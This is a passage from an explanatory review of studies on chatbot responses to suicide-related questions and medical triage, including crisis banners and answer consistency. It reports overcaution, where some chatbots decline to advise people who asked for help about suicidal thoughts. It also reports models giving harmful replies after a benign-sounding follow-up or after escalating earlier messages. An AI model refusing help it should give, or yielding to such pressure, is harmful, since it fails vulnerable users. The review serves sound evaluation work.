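*Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps* (Cantor, Huang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test in March 2026 with newer models: GPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Scout. The researchers, who included McBain and several others from the first study, sent each question 100 times through the consumer app and 100 times through the *application programming interface* (API), the connection developers use to build a model into their own products. A language model sorted the 30,000 replies into direct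 and nondirect, and its labels matched those of human coders on 96.3% of a sample of 300.

The paper's counts for each question show where the replies varied. In 222 of the 300 combinations of question, model and mode of access, all 100 replies fell into the same category. Direct responses made up between 10% and 90% of the replies in only 37 combinations, including 16 of the 50 high-risk ones and one of the 50 low-risk ones. In the apps alone, 10 of the 25 high-risk combinations fell in this range.

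The next table shows how often two replies would match on whether they answer directly, first for the same high-risk question and then for two different ones. The rates are calculated by applying the agreement formula to the apps' high-risk counts.

| App | Direct responses to high-risk questions | Agreement on the same question | Agreement on two different questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 41% | 68% | 48% |
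| Claude | 61% | 99% | 41% |
| Gemini | 85% | 82% | 73% |
| Grok | 18% | 89% | 66% |
| Llama | 38% | 72% | 48% |

Claude's app was almost perfectly consistent when a question was repeated. It always answered three of the five high-risk questions, never answered a fourth and answered the fifth 3 times in 100. But a user who expected it to treat one of these questions as it had treated another would have been wrong more often than right. ChatGPT's app was unpredictable both when a question was repeated and from one question to another. Some of the difference between questions may be sensible, since they ask for different things even though clinicians rated their risk similarly.

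How the models were accessed affected their responses as much as which model was used. Across all five models, 24.8% of API replies to very-high-risk questions were direct, compared with 4.6% in the apps. On one of these questions, Claude gave a direct response in all 100 API runs and in none of the app runs. Gemini was the exception, giving direct responses slightly more often in its app than through the API. Companies add instructions and moderation to their own apps, and someone who uses the same model in another developer's product may not get that protection.

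The two RAND tests also show how much a chatbot's habits can change between versions. The table gives the share of direct responses.

| Chatbot | Risk level | October 2024, cloud service | March 2026, API | March 2026, app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | High | 78% | 61% | 41% |
| ChatGPT | Very high | 0% | 0.2% | 6% |
| Claude | High | 69% | 95% | 61% |
| Claude | Very high | 0% | 48% | 0% |
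| Gemini | High | 20% | 65% | 85% |
| Gemini | Very high | 0% | 16% | 14% |

Gemini was the most cautious of the three models in 2024 but the least cautious of the three apps by 2026, so anyone who still expected its 2024 behavior would have been badly wrong. Although people coded the 2024 replies and a classifier coded most of the later ones, both tests used the same definition of a direct response, and coding errors are unlikely to explain changes this large.

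### The maker of a mental health chatbot runs the same questions

In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) also reran the 30 questions to compare three OpenAI models with Ash, a chatbot built for mental health support. Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash. The first version of the paper, from January 2026, covers 12,000 replies from Ash, GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

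Ash gave a direct response in 11% of runs, compared with 54% to 68% for the OpenAI models. It never responded directly to a high-risk question, while the OpenAI models did in 34% to 79% of runs. But it also gave direct responses to only 5% of very-low-risk questions, such as requests for national statistics, which the OpenAI models always answered. In the January paper, Stamatis and colleagues credited Ash with adjusting its directness to risk more appropriately than the other models. They are more cautious in a later version, writing that directness is not by itself a measure of safety and that Ash's low rates might reflect "indiscriminate avoidance".

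The later version adds Gemini 3 Flash, which gave direct responses in 22% of runs overall and never to a high-risk question. Cantor and colleagues sent the same 30 questions to a preview version of the same model, also through the API and at the same temperature, and got direct responses in 71% of runs overall and 65% of runs on high-risk questions. The difference may come from the scoring, since each team used its own automated method, or from any changes Google made to the model between the tests. It is larger than most differences between companies within either study, so a direct-response rate from one study doesn't reliably predict what another would find.

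The paper also reports a test in which the models received a risky request, then a short follow-up that gave an innocent reason for it. On suicide and self-harm, the follow-up raised the share of harmful replies from 0.4% to 10% for Ash and from 12.7% to 58.1% for Kimi K2, a Chinese model, but the share fell from 29% to 23% for GPT-5.2.

The authors then examined 10,000 real Ash conversations from September 2025 and 10,000 from December, all from users who had agreed to share their data for research. Ash, like Claude, has a separate classifier that can display a crisis banner. A language model checked each conversation four times for suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and clinicians reviewed the conversations that the model flagged but the classifier had missed.

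The classifier caught 456 of the flagged conversations. The clinicians confirmed 80 more that it had missed. In 77 of those, the written reply still gave crisis details, so the users got a hotline in the text but no banner. The other three all concerned self-harm without suicidal intent. The language model that did the flagging was also inconsistent. Of the 576 September conversations it flagged at least once, it flagged 231 in only one of its four readings.

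Real conversations contain language that researchers would be unlikely to invent. One user had set up a private code with the chatbot Ash, using shapes and colours to describe how bad things were. When the user later wrote only in the code, the classifier missed the message, but Ash recognised its meaning and gave crisis contact details.

The later version concludes that at most about 0.5% of all conversations involve a missed risk. This estimate comes from 600 randomly chosen conversations read by clinicians who could not see the automated labels. They found suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six, and confirmed that all six users had received crisis details. Most conversations involve no risk, however, and a user in crisis needs to know the failure rate among conversations that do. Zero failures in six cases are statistically compatible with a rate as high as 46%. The three failures among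 the 80 conversations that the classifier missed give a better idea of this rate, although these 80 include only conversations that the language model flagged.

The people in these conversations had chosen a mental health app, so they may write differently from someone who mentions suicide to a general assistant in the middle of another task.

### What happens after the first referral

All the tests with the 30 questions stop after one reply. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* tested 17 chatbots in longer scripted conversations in September 2026. A simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts in one of 15 ways, spanning three levels of severity, and the researchers ran each opening ten times on each chatbot. The first reply told the user to seek outside help in 99.7% of the 2,550 conversations, so this advice hardly varied between chatbots, phrasings or repeated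 runs.

The simulated user then refused the help, and kept refusing for up to ten messages as long as the chatbot kept recommending it. Claude Opus 5.5 nearly always dropped the referral after the first refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash repeated it through all ten in 99.3% of conversations. Other chatbots were less predictable. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, continued through all ten refusals in 54.7% of its conversations. The severity of the disclosure explains only a little of this variation. Across all the chatbots, referrals continued through an average of 4.3 refusals when users stated an intent to act, and 3.0 when they expressed a passive wish to be dead.

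Chatbots that stopped recommending outside help after a user refused it sometimes kept asking about her safety. The four Claude models asked about it in at least 90% of their replies after a refusal, and Gemini 3.7 Flash did so in 2%. When the user changed the subject to medieval history, Claude Opus 5.5 brought up outside help again in 76% of conversations. The user might think the chatbot had accepted her refusal and then forgotten it.

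The researchers do not think anyone knows how persistently a chatbot should urge users to seek outside help. They are more critical of chatbots for rarely asking what keeps users from seeking help and for presenting themselves as the user's source of support. Only 2% of the replies that urged outside help after a refusal asked that question, and the chatbots that stopped referring users sooner were more likely to present themselves this way. In all five cases where the researchers could compare two versions of a chatbot, the newer one stopped referring users sooner. They tested the models through an API without the companies' instructions, so the results may not carry over to the apps.

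Earlier messages can also make a chatbot less likely to refuse. In 2025, Live Science reporters asked the web version of ChatGPT two high-risk questions and then a very-high-risk one, which it answered in detail. ChatGPT flagged and removed the last question as a possible violation of its rules but still displayed the answer.

### Older tests that found stable answers

Two tests of models from 2024 seem to show that chatbots respond predictably to questions about suicide and self-harm. The tests are out of date for current products, but they show that a chatbot can respond consistently without responding well.

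In *The Goldilocks Zone*, Van Meter, Wheaton and colleagues (2025) entered ten search queries about suicide three times each into five tools between February and May 2024. Some of the queries came from people who later went to hospital because of suicidal thoughts or behaviour. Of the 150 replies, 79% were supportive in tone, but only 24% gave a hotline number and 4% included anything from evidence-based treatments. Nearly all of ChatGPT's replies were versions of the same message, which apologised, said it could not help and suggested talking to someone. A version of GPT-4 for hospital staff gave the same responses in every session.

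Replies were more similar within each tool than between tools. Gemini gave a hotline number in 29 of its 30 replies, while ChatGPT and both versions of GPT-4 never gave one. Microsoft's Copilot varied the most and produced all of the harmful content, mainly through the links below its answers.

Even the tools that gave stable replies were inconsistent in when they showed warnings. ChatGPT attached a notice about a possible breach of its content policy to 17 of its 30 replies. Every query ran three times, so the count would have been a multiple of three if the notice had depended only on the query. At least one query must therefore have triggered the notice on some runs and not on others. The same is true of GPT-4, which attached 11 notices. A user might well remember being told they may have broken the rules for longer than they remember the sympathetic wording.

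The other test asked models to judge replies instead of writing them. In *Competency of Large Language Models in Evaluating Appropriate Responses to Suicidal Ideation*, McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2025) used SIRI-2, a training questionnaire for people who work with suicidal patients. It contains 24 patient remarks, each with two possible clinician replies, and respondents rate each reply from −3 (highly inappropriate) to +3 (highly appropriate). In mid-2024, three team members each gave the questionnaire to ChatGPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

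The correlation between repeated sets of ratings was 0.99 for Claude, 0.98 for ChatGPT and 0.73 for Gemini. A high correlation does not rule out a shift between runs, because the correlation would stay high even if a model rated every reply one point more generously the second time. All three models were more lenient than the panel of suicide experts behind the questionnaire, by 0.6 to 0.9 points on average.

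Claude's total distance from the experts' answers was 36.7, where lower is better, compared with 41.0 for a group of American counsellors who had just finished suicide intervention training. ChatGPT scored 45.7, close to doctoral students in clinical psychology, and Gemini scored 54.5, close to school staff without training. The researchers point out that judging replies is a different skill from writing them, so a model that can recognise a good reply in a questionnaire may still not write one.

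*Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, a review of earlier research, describes a starker example of a chatbot giving the same answer regardless of urgency. In a study of written cases about military veterans, GPT-4o recommended hospital for all of them, including the mild ones.

### What counting direct responses leaves out

Two of the medium-risk questions in the test by Cantor and colleagues ask for advice about suicidal thoughts, and a direct response to questions of this kind is usually a good sign. Four of the five apps responded directly at least 90% of the time. Grok's app never did in 200 runs, although the same model always did through the API. The app was therefore perfectly consistent on these two questions while declining every time to advise someone who had asked for help.

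About two thirds of the direct responses to high- and very-high-risk questions included a referral to a crisis service or a professional. Some nondirect responses did too, such as a refusal followed by a link to a list of helplines. The study could therefore code two replies as opposites when both offered a helpline, or give a careful answer the same code as a reckless one. The researchers call directness "a coarse safety proxy" for this reason. They also saved the apps' replies as plain text, which may leave out crisis banners.

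Clinicians disagree much more about the quality of chatbot replies than about their content. In the study by Cantor and colleagues, two human coders agreed 97% of the time on whether a reply was direct. The clinicians who reviewed Ash's conversations agreed just as often on whether they contained a risk and a crisis resource. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), by contrast, three psychiatrists used a shared scoring guide to rate 360 chatbot replies on eight aspects of quality. Their intraclass correlations, a measure of agreement, ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, below the minimum of 0.40 that researchers usually want. The psychiatrists disagreed most about replies on suicide and self-harm and least about those on attention deficit disorder.

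The psychiatrists disagreed systematically. Each had a coherent view of how much risk to tolerate and how firmly a chatbot should direct people, and applied it throughout. Gaps between raters reached 1.69 points on a five-point scale, wider than the 0.6 to 0.9 points by which the models departed from the experts on the seven-point SIRI-2 scale, though the comparison is rough because the scales and tasks differ. The psychiatrists' agreement scores of 0.09 to 0.30 can't be fairly compared with the models' 0.73 to 0.99, because the models' scores measure each model's agreement with itself. A psychiatrist who rated the same replies twice might be just as consistent. But the psychiatrists' low scores do mean that averaging scores from more raters would not produce a standard that most psychiatrists recognise as their own.

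These scores don't measure how a reply affects the person who reads it. The researchers opened a fresh session for each question and, in the apps, switched off memory wherever they could, so the testers had no history with the chatbot and nothing at stake. The Ash conversations provide one example of a real user's reaction. In one of the three conversations that the clinicians counted as failures, Ash talked the user through an urge to self-harm without mentioning a crisis line. The user left feedback afterwards saying that the urge had gone away.

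## The 2026 test of ChatGPT Health on urgent care and crisis warnings

In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Nature Medicine, 2026), Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested OpenAI's health service within days of its launch on 7 January 2026. The study covers two kinds of escalation, triage (judging how urgently someone needs care) and the crisis banner with the 988 hotline. It recorded these banners, which the RAND tests may have missed. No users took part, so the study measures inconsistency but not trust.

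### How the test worked

The researchers, most of them at the Mount Sinai hospital system in New York, wrote two versions of each of 30 medical scenarios. One gave only symptoms and history, and the other added findings such as laboratory results, vital signs and an examination. They then made 16 variants of each of the 60 vignettes by changing the patient's race and sex, with or without a remark from a friend or relative, and with or without an obstacle such as poor insurance. They entered each of the 960 messages once, in a new chat.

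The study ran each message only once, so it measured inconsistency across wordings, not across repeated runs of the same message. The wordings varied in details that mostly should not affect how urgently a person needs care. Differences among the 16 responses to a vignette could come from either these details or chance, while 16 matching responses would mean that neither had made a visible difference.

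Every message ended with a form that required ChatGPT Health to give a short explanation, one letter and a confidence percentage. The letters meant staying at home (A), seeing a doctor in the next few weeks (B), seeing one within 24–48 hours (C) or going to the emergency room now (D). It had to choose a letter even if it would normally ask questions first. Three physicians decided the correct letter for each vignette. They accepted only one letter for half of the vignettes and either of two neighbouring letters for the other half, which were borderline cases.

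### Triage results

On the vignettes with one correct letter, ChatGPT Health did well in the middle of the scale and badly at both ends.

| Correct advice | Responses | Correct | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 128 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| Doctor within weeks | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| Doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| Emergency room now | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

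Some press reports exaggerated both errors. All 33 under-triaged emergency responses advised seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours, which is a dangerous delay in an emergency, but EMARKETER's *ChatGPT Health shows inconsistent safety safeguards in high-risk medical scenarios* describes emergency patients who were often told to stay at home or wait for a routine appointment. Most of the over-triaged responses suggested a scheduled appointment and none suggested the emergency room, but Health Tech World's *ChatGPT Health ‘could feasibly lead to unnecessary harm and death’, expert warns* says that 64.8% of patients at no real risk were sent for immediate care.

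Adding test results to the message often changed the advice, sometimes for good reason. A negative strep test, for example, is a reason to worry less about a sore throat. Among people who could safely stay at home, the share who got overly urgent advice fell from 95% to 34% when the message included test results.

Laboratory results had the opposite effect in diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. The results confirmed the emergency, yet ChatGPT Health under-triaged 5 of the 16 messages that included them and none of the 16 that left them out. By the agreement formula from the first section, two patients with those same results would get the same advice only about 57% of the time.

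Remarks from friends and relatives made ChatGPT Health more likely to change its advice in the borderline vignettes. The advice differed from the vignette's baseline in 32 of 240 responses with a remark and in 8 of 240 without one. The remarks were typically false reassurance, such as a friend saying it was nothing serious, but some raised a false alarm. Of the 40 changes, 21 were towards less urgent care. Of the 32 changes that followed a remark, 30 stayed within the range the physicians accepted.

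When a friend's reassurance was included, the share of ChatGPT Health's responses that changed rose fourfold. The odds ratio for a change, toward either more or less urgent care, was 11.7. Health Tech World reported this as ChatGPT Health being nearly 12 times more likely to play down symptoms. In cases with only one correct answer, the reassurance did not increase under-triage.

A user could not have spotted the bad advice from ChatGPT Health's stated confidence. In their published reply to the journal's reviewers, Ramaswamy and colleagues report that this confidence averaged 79% for correct responses and 76% for incorrect ones. The difference disappeared when they compared responses to the same vignette.

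### When the crisis banner appeared

One scenario in the paper's first draft described a 27-year-old who was having suicidal thoughts and had a method in mind. The banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message included only symptoms and history, and in none of the 16 when it also included normal test results. A reviewer asked whether this would happen in other scenarios, so the researchers wrote five more. A supplementary table by Ramaswamy and colleagues gives the counts for all seven. Active suicidal thoughts are thoughts of killing oneself, while passive ones are closer to a wish not to wake up.

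| Scenario | Coded risk | Banner with test results | Banner without test results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weeks of suicidal thoughts, seeking help | Active, method in mind | 0 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| Sleep-deprived new parent | Active, method in mind | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| First suicidal thoughts, under acute stress | Active, method in mind | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| After losing a job | Active, no method | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
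| After antidepressants failed | Active, no method | 16 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| While drinking alcohol | Active, no method | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Worsening depression | Passive | 2 of 16 | 0 of 16 |

The banner appeared in 41 of 224 responses, or 18%. Of the 14 vignettes, each with 16 responses, ten never got the banner and two got it every time. If every response had the same 18% chance of a banner, only about 4% of vignettes would go 16 responses without one. The content of the message therefore mattered far more than chance, and the patient's race or sex and the friend's remark usually made no difference.

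Two responses to the same vignette would either both show the banner or both omit it about 95% of the time, compared with 68% for responses to two different vignettes. In most of the matches, neither response had a banner, so this consistency isn't reassuring.

Including test results in the message also had no consistent effect on the banner. The banner disappeared when they were included in the first scenario, but appeared more often when they were included in the antidepressant scenario. A detector with a cut-off could produce both patterns if the extra text moved one message below the cut-off and the other above it. The study tested the product from outside, so it cannot confirm this explanation.

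### Whether the warnings were inverted

According to the paper's abstract, the banner appeared more often for patients who described no specific method than for those who did. Girish Nadkarni, Mount Sinai's chief AI officer and a co-author, went further in a statement carried by Gizmodo, calling the alerts "inverted relative to clinical risk".

Overall, the banner appeared less often for people with a method in mind (16 of 96 responses, 17%) than for people with active thoughts but no method (23 of 96, 24%). Even if all 192 responses were independent, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in five.

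All 39 of these banners came from two scenarios, one in each group, so the responses were far from independent. The other two scenarios in each group produced no banners. Without the antidepressant scenario, the figures would be 17% for people with a method in mind and zero for people without one, which reverses the finding.

The direction also depends on which version of the message one looks at.

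| Version of the message | Method in mind | No method |
|---|---|---|
| With test results | 0 of 48 | 16 of 48 |
| Without test results | 16 of 48 | 7 of 48 |

The crisis banner appeared less often for people with a method in mind than for those without one only when the message included test results. Few people would include blood results in a message about wanting to die, and without them the banner appeared more than twice as often for people with a method in mind.

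The antidepressant scenario may also be miscoded. The supplement's title for it refers to passive suicidal thoughts, but the table counts it as active. If it were moved to the passive group, no scenario with active thoughts and no method would have produced a banner. The researchers tested the 27-year-old's scenario between 9 and 11 January and the five additional ones on 27 January, and they acknowledge that OpenAI may have been running a different version of the model by then.

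In their reply to the reviewers, the researchers write that "no systematic relationship emerged" between the banner and either severity or test results. That describes the table more accurately than "inverted." The table still shows a serious failure, since 80 of the 96 responses to people with a method in mind had no banner.

The study counted only banners, so some responses without one may still have given a hotline in the text, as Ash usually did when its classifier missed a risk. In the 27-year-old's scenario, all 32 responses advised seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours, whether or not the banner appeared.

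Ramaswamy and colleagues cite Lee and See to argue that users cannot learn when to rely on a system whose reliability is inconsistent. But their own results are closer to the earlier example of habitual wording, since a person who always described her situation the same way would usually see the banner either every time or never.

### Objections from reviewers and OpenAI

One reviewer doubted that real users write like the vignettes and expected most people in an emergency to call 911 rather than use ChatGPT Health. The researchers replied that the service is free and available at all hours, including for emergencies, and that HealthBench, OpenAI's set of health tests, includes emergency referrals. They also argued that clear, complete vignettes should make triage easier, so the service was unlikely to do better with real users. But real users can answer follow-up questions, which the test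 did not allow.

The messages were certainly artificial. Both templates opened with a question about what "these results" might mean, even though one contained no results. A suicidal person in the test was asking for help with results, and also for a letter from A to D and a confidence percentage. The banner might work differently for someone who simply wrote that she wanted to die.

Another reviewer pointed out that the emergency figure covers only two conditions. ChatGPT Health under-triaged the patient in 28 of 32 responses about an asthma attack and 5 of 32 about diabetic ketoacidosis. Its asthma responses often identified the warning signs but treated the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring. The researchers then tested four textbook emergencies (stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta), and ChatGPT Health directed the patient to the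 emergency room in all 128 responses.

Adding these lowers the under-triage rate from 52% to 17% (33 of 192), and then leaving out asthma lowers it further to 3% (5 of 160). Each rate depends on which conditions the researchers chose, so none is the rate for emergencies in general. The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that the service recognised obvious emergencies but could miss one that was still developing.

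The same reviewer argued that the study was not really 960 separate tests, because most variants hardly changed the response. This is a fair criticism, since the totals make the results look more precise than they are. Sixteen nearly identical responses about one asthma attack show that the error was stable, but they are little evidence of how ChatGPT Health responds to other illnesses.

OpenAI welcomed independent research but said the study did not reflect typical use, according to Health Tech World. EMARKETER reports that the company told NBC News the service is meant for back-and-forth questions, not a single response to a fixed scenario. This objection is reasonable for the triage results but weaker for the banner results, because a warning that appears only after several exchanges would miss anyone who leaves after the first.

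### Retests with newer models and natural wording

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, partly tested OpenAI's objection. They gave the 60 vignettes, without the added remarks or obstacles, to six newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They also rewrote the vignettes in a patient's words, and a physician checked that the facts and urgency stayed the same. When a model answered in prose, two AI judges converted its main recommendation to a letter.

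| Wording and answer format | All vignettes: acceptable advice | Four emergency vignettes: under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording and form | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original wording, free answer | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Natural wording, free answer | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Natural wording, one letter only | 84.4% | 20.8% |

Results were worst when prompts were naturally worded and the model could answer freely, the format closest to ordinary use. An earlier version of the paper argued that natural conversation improves triage, based on 17 cases the researchers had developed with AI, but they now say this does not hold in general. In one of those cases, about asthma, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 runs when it had to choose a lettered option and in all 25 when it could answer freely.

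The responses behind the 50% under-triage rate were less alarming than the number suggests, though it is close to the original 52%. All the responses counted as under-triage fell into the 24–48 hour category, and they usually advised being seen the same day. For the version of ketoacidosis without test results, the models advised the patient to check her glucose and ketones at once and to go to the emergency department if they were high or she could not check. When asked to answer the same message with one letter, the models chose the emergency room in all 12 runs. A user's request for a short answer can therefore change how urgent the advice appears.

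A physician who checked a sample of the free answers rated 20 of 23 as safe and disagreed that the asthma patient had to go to the emergency room immediately, so part of the original failure rate may reflect disagreement between doctors. The fairest comparison for the 16.7% in the table is 25% rather than 52%, because ChatGPT Health had under-triaged one of the same four messages.

Friends' remarks affected Claude Opus 4.6, a newer model, much more than they had affected ChatGPT Health. Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave Claude Opus all 16 variants of the ketoacidosis vignette without test results. It recommended emergency care in all eight variants without a remark but in only one of the eight with a remark. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in all 16.

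Some of the same researchers looked for the source of the format effect inside three small open-weight models. In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) could tell from a model's internal activity whether a case was an emergency, about equally well with either answer format. The signal was weaker at the point where the model chose an answer letter. Multiple choice raised two models' scores and lowered the third's, so no simple correction can turn a test score into an estimate of real-world performance.

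Other tests of newer models found fewer missed emergencies, though they used different cases. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4 of 50 high-risk respiratory cases, compared with 8 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11 for Grok 4.1. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) found that 23 of 415 chatbot responses to psychiatric emergencies (5.5%) under-triaged the case. About 97% of all the chatbots' errors overstated the urgency.

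The psychiatric chatbots did worst with people who needed an assessment within a week, whereas ChatGPT Health did best in the middle of its urgency scale. Still, their misses resembled ChatGPT Health's asthma errors. They often identified a severe decline but rated it less urgent because the person had no active suicidal intent or other standard sign of an emergency. They also reported high confidence in their ratings for all 23 missed emergencies.

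All these tests score one response at a time. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a set of triage tests for patients' questions, includes a ChatGPT-5.5 reply about dizziness that combined self-care advice, conditions for seeking urgent care and a request for more information. A single letter cannot represent such a reply. Testers would also have to continue the conversation to see whether the chatbot would change its advice once the patient answered.

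None of these studies retested ChatGPT Health or its banner. The service ran on GPT-5-mini in January, but eWeek's *OpenAI Makes ChatGPT Health Available to US Adults on Web and iOS* reports that paying users now get GPT-5.6 Sol and free users GPT-5.5 Instant. The January rates therefore come from a model the service no longer uses. Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that newer models respond much better to simulated users in obvious crisis but still sometimes respond poorly when suicide comes up in fiction or role-play. A better model would not necessarily make the banner more reliable, because a separate detector may control it.

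## How stable chatbot medical advice is when users and wording change

The ChatGPT Health test could not fully separate the effects of wording and chance. Other teams have repeated medical questions word for word, which isolates chance, or have changed only details that should not affect the answer. Many of them used exam questions, which have answer keys, so they could also check whether a changed answer was better or worse.

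### The same question asked again

A chatbot can get almost the same exam score every time while changing many of its answers. In *Performance of large language models*, Bertschmann, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave three models the same 335 multiple-choice questions on radiation and cancer biology five times in late 2023. GPT-4's score stayed between 269 and 274. Its score rose by one from the fourth attempt to the fifth, but 32 answers changed: 12 from wrong to right, 11 from right to wrong and 9 from one wrong option to another. GPT-4 gave the same answer all five times to 79% of the questions, compared with 61% for GPT-3.5. A patient who asks one question could therefore get a different answer on another attempt, even if the model's overall score is stable.

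Later models also change their answers. *Performance of the Large Language Models*, a study of China's nursing licence exam, put 237 questions to four AI systems twice. GPT-4o gave the same answer both times to 70% of the questions, and DeepSeek V3 to 87%. Treatment recommendations can vary as much. *Large Language Models in Multidisciplinary Decision-Making for Hepatopancreatobiliary Oncology* asked models four times how to treat each of 107 patients with cancers of the liver, pancreas or bile ducts. On average, a repeated recommendation differed from the first in 12.8% of cases for Gemini 3 Pro, 22.7% for GPT-5.2 and 28.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Hospitals discuss such patients in specialist teams, so these cases are harder than most questions patients ask.

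Model updates add to the variation over longer periods. *Promise and pitfalls of AI chatbots in complex decision-making* repeated 12 scenarios about thyroid nodules and thyroid cancer between April 2024 and March 2025. Gemini changed its answer in seven, Copilot in five and ChatGPT in four. The changes moved some advice closer to medical guidelines and some further away.

Replies to ordinary patient questions look steadier. In *Examiner stratification reveals clinically relevant variability in large language model answers*, Alqahtani, Algarni and colleagues (2026) asked three chatbots 50 questions about root canal treatment, six times each, in December 2025. The replies hardly varied in length. Gemini 3 Flash's wording varied the most, but the meaning of its replies stayed the most consistent. *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026) tested both models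 on 15 questions from public discussions of bird flu. It used five rephrasings designed to make the models reason step by step, and ran each prompt 30 times. The meaning of both models' replies stayed highly consistent across runs and rephrasings.

The contrast with exams comes partly from how consistency was measured. An exam answer either changes or stays the same, whereas Alqahtani's team used software that scores how similar two whole replies are in meaning. Two replies could score as very similar because they explain a root canal in nearly the same way, even if one advised seeing a dentist tonight and the other next week.

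### Whether a steady answer is more likely to be right

If chatbots varied mainly on questions they get wrong, a user could ask twice and distrust any answer that changed. In *Assessing the Accuracy and Reliability of Large Language Models in Psychiatry*, Hanss, Sarma and colleagues (2025) found some evidence of this pattern in older models. They gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o 150 multiple-choice questions from a psychiatry textbook, asking each question ten times.

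GPT-4 got 126 questions right and 24 wrong on its first attempt. It gave the same answer all ten times to 90% of the questions it got right, but to only 25% of those it got wrong. By these figures, about 5% of the answers that never changed were wrong, compared with nearly 60% of its first answers to the other questions. The models' stated confidence was a far less useful guide to whether an answer was right. GPT-4o put its chance of answering well at more than 70 out of 100 on every question, including those it got wrong.

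An example shows why repetition helps and when it stops helping. Suppose a model has learned the right answer to 80 of 100 questions and a wrong answer to 5. On the other 15, it picks at random between two options, one of which is right.

- Asked once, it is right 87.5% of the time.
- Asked twice, it gives matching answers to about 92.5 questions, and 90.5% of those answers are right.
- Asked ten times, it almost never gives ten matching answers by guessing, so about 94% of its completely steady answers are right.

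The last 6% are wrong answers the model has learned, and repeating the question, however many times, will not reveal them. Asking twice, which is as much as most people would do, gains only three percentage points.

In the psychiatry test, Hanss and colleagues showed each model its earlier answers to the same question, so the runs were not independent. This resembles asking again in the same chat more than asking in a new one. The textbook was also online before OpenAI trained the models, so they may have memorised some answers.

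Evidence from later models is less direct. In the nursing exam, when a model gave the same answer twice, that answer was correct 93% of the time for DeepSeek V3 and 86% of the time for GPT-4o. Someone who treated a repeated answer from GPT-4o as confirmed would therefore have been wrong about one time in seven.

Consistency is a poor guide to which model to use. In the cancer study, Gemini 3 Pro was the most consistent model but agreed with the hospital's specialists in only 67.3% of cases, while the much less consistent GPT-4o agreed in 72.9%. *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026) found a larger mismatch when it varied the prompts given to small models. Gemma 2 was the most consistent and the least accurate, with 33.0% to 43.5% of its answers correct. The paper calls such models "reliably wrong". Neither study shows whether a current model's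 more consistent answers are more often right than its less consistent ones, so the psychiatry result may not apply to the chatbots people use now.

### Changes of tone, typing and gender

Patients exaggerate, hedge and make typing errors, and none of this should change their treatment. Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) tested whether such differences change chatbots' medical advice in *The Medium is the Message*. They took questions to cancer clinics and posts from a Reddit forum where people ask doctors for advice, and made nine altered versions of each. Two versions swapped or removed the patient's gender, and two made the tone uncertain or "colorful" (more dramatic). The other five changed only the typing: spelling errors, extra spaces, exclamation marks, all capitals and all lower case.

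GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3 and a medical model called Palmyra-Med answered each version three times. The smaller Llama model then labelled whether each answer told the patient to manage at home, see a clinician, or have a test or other resource. Because answers also vary by chance, the researchers compared each change with the variation from repeating the original message. The table shows the increase over this baseline in percentage points.

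| Change to the message | Advice on managing at home changed | Advice on seeing a clinician changed | Wrongly switched to managing at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dramatic tone | 12.9 | 5.4 | 5.9 |
| Uncertain tone | 9.8 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 1.7 | 5.1 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 3.1 | 1.8 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 0.9 | 3.1 |
| All capitals | 5.4 | 2.1 | 2.9 |

Dramatic language had the largest effect, but that effect is the hardest to interpret. A language model did the rewriting, and a more dramatic account of a symptom can make the symptom itself sound different. The typing changes are cleaner evidence because a simple program made them without altering the medical facts. Even so, the advice on managing at home changed in 5 to 7 more cases per hundred.

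As with the exam scores, these changes did not show up in overall accuracy, which stayed about the same. But after the researchers added extra spaces, the models made about 7% more errors for female patients than for male patients.

Gourabathina and colleagues also tested diagnosis in simulated conversations between a patient and a chatbot. Even with this back-and-forth, accuracy fell by 5 to 9 points after every kind of change they tried. They claim that such changes are likely to affect the advice, but not that a particular change will always shift it in the same direction.

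A doctor might also react to a patient's tone, so researchers next compared models with doctors. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) found that models changed their treatment advice more than clinicians did when gender or style changed. Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) then compared ten physicians with five models, including GPT-4o, in a larger study, *Sense and Sensitivity*. Each physician saw only one version of any case. The researchers asked every model three times and took the majority answer, which removes some of the random variation a user would see.

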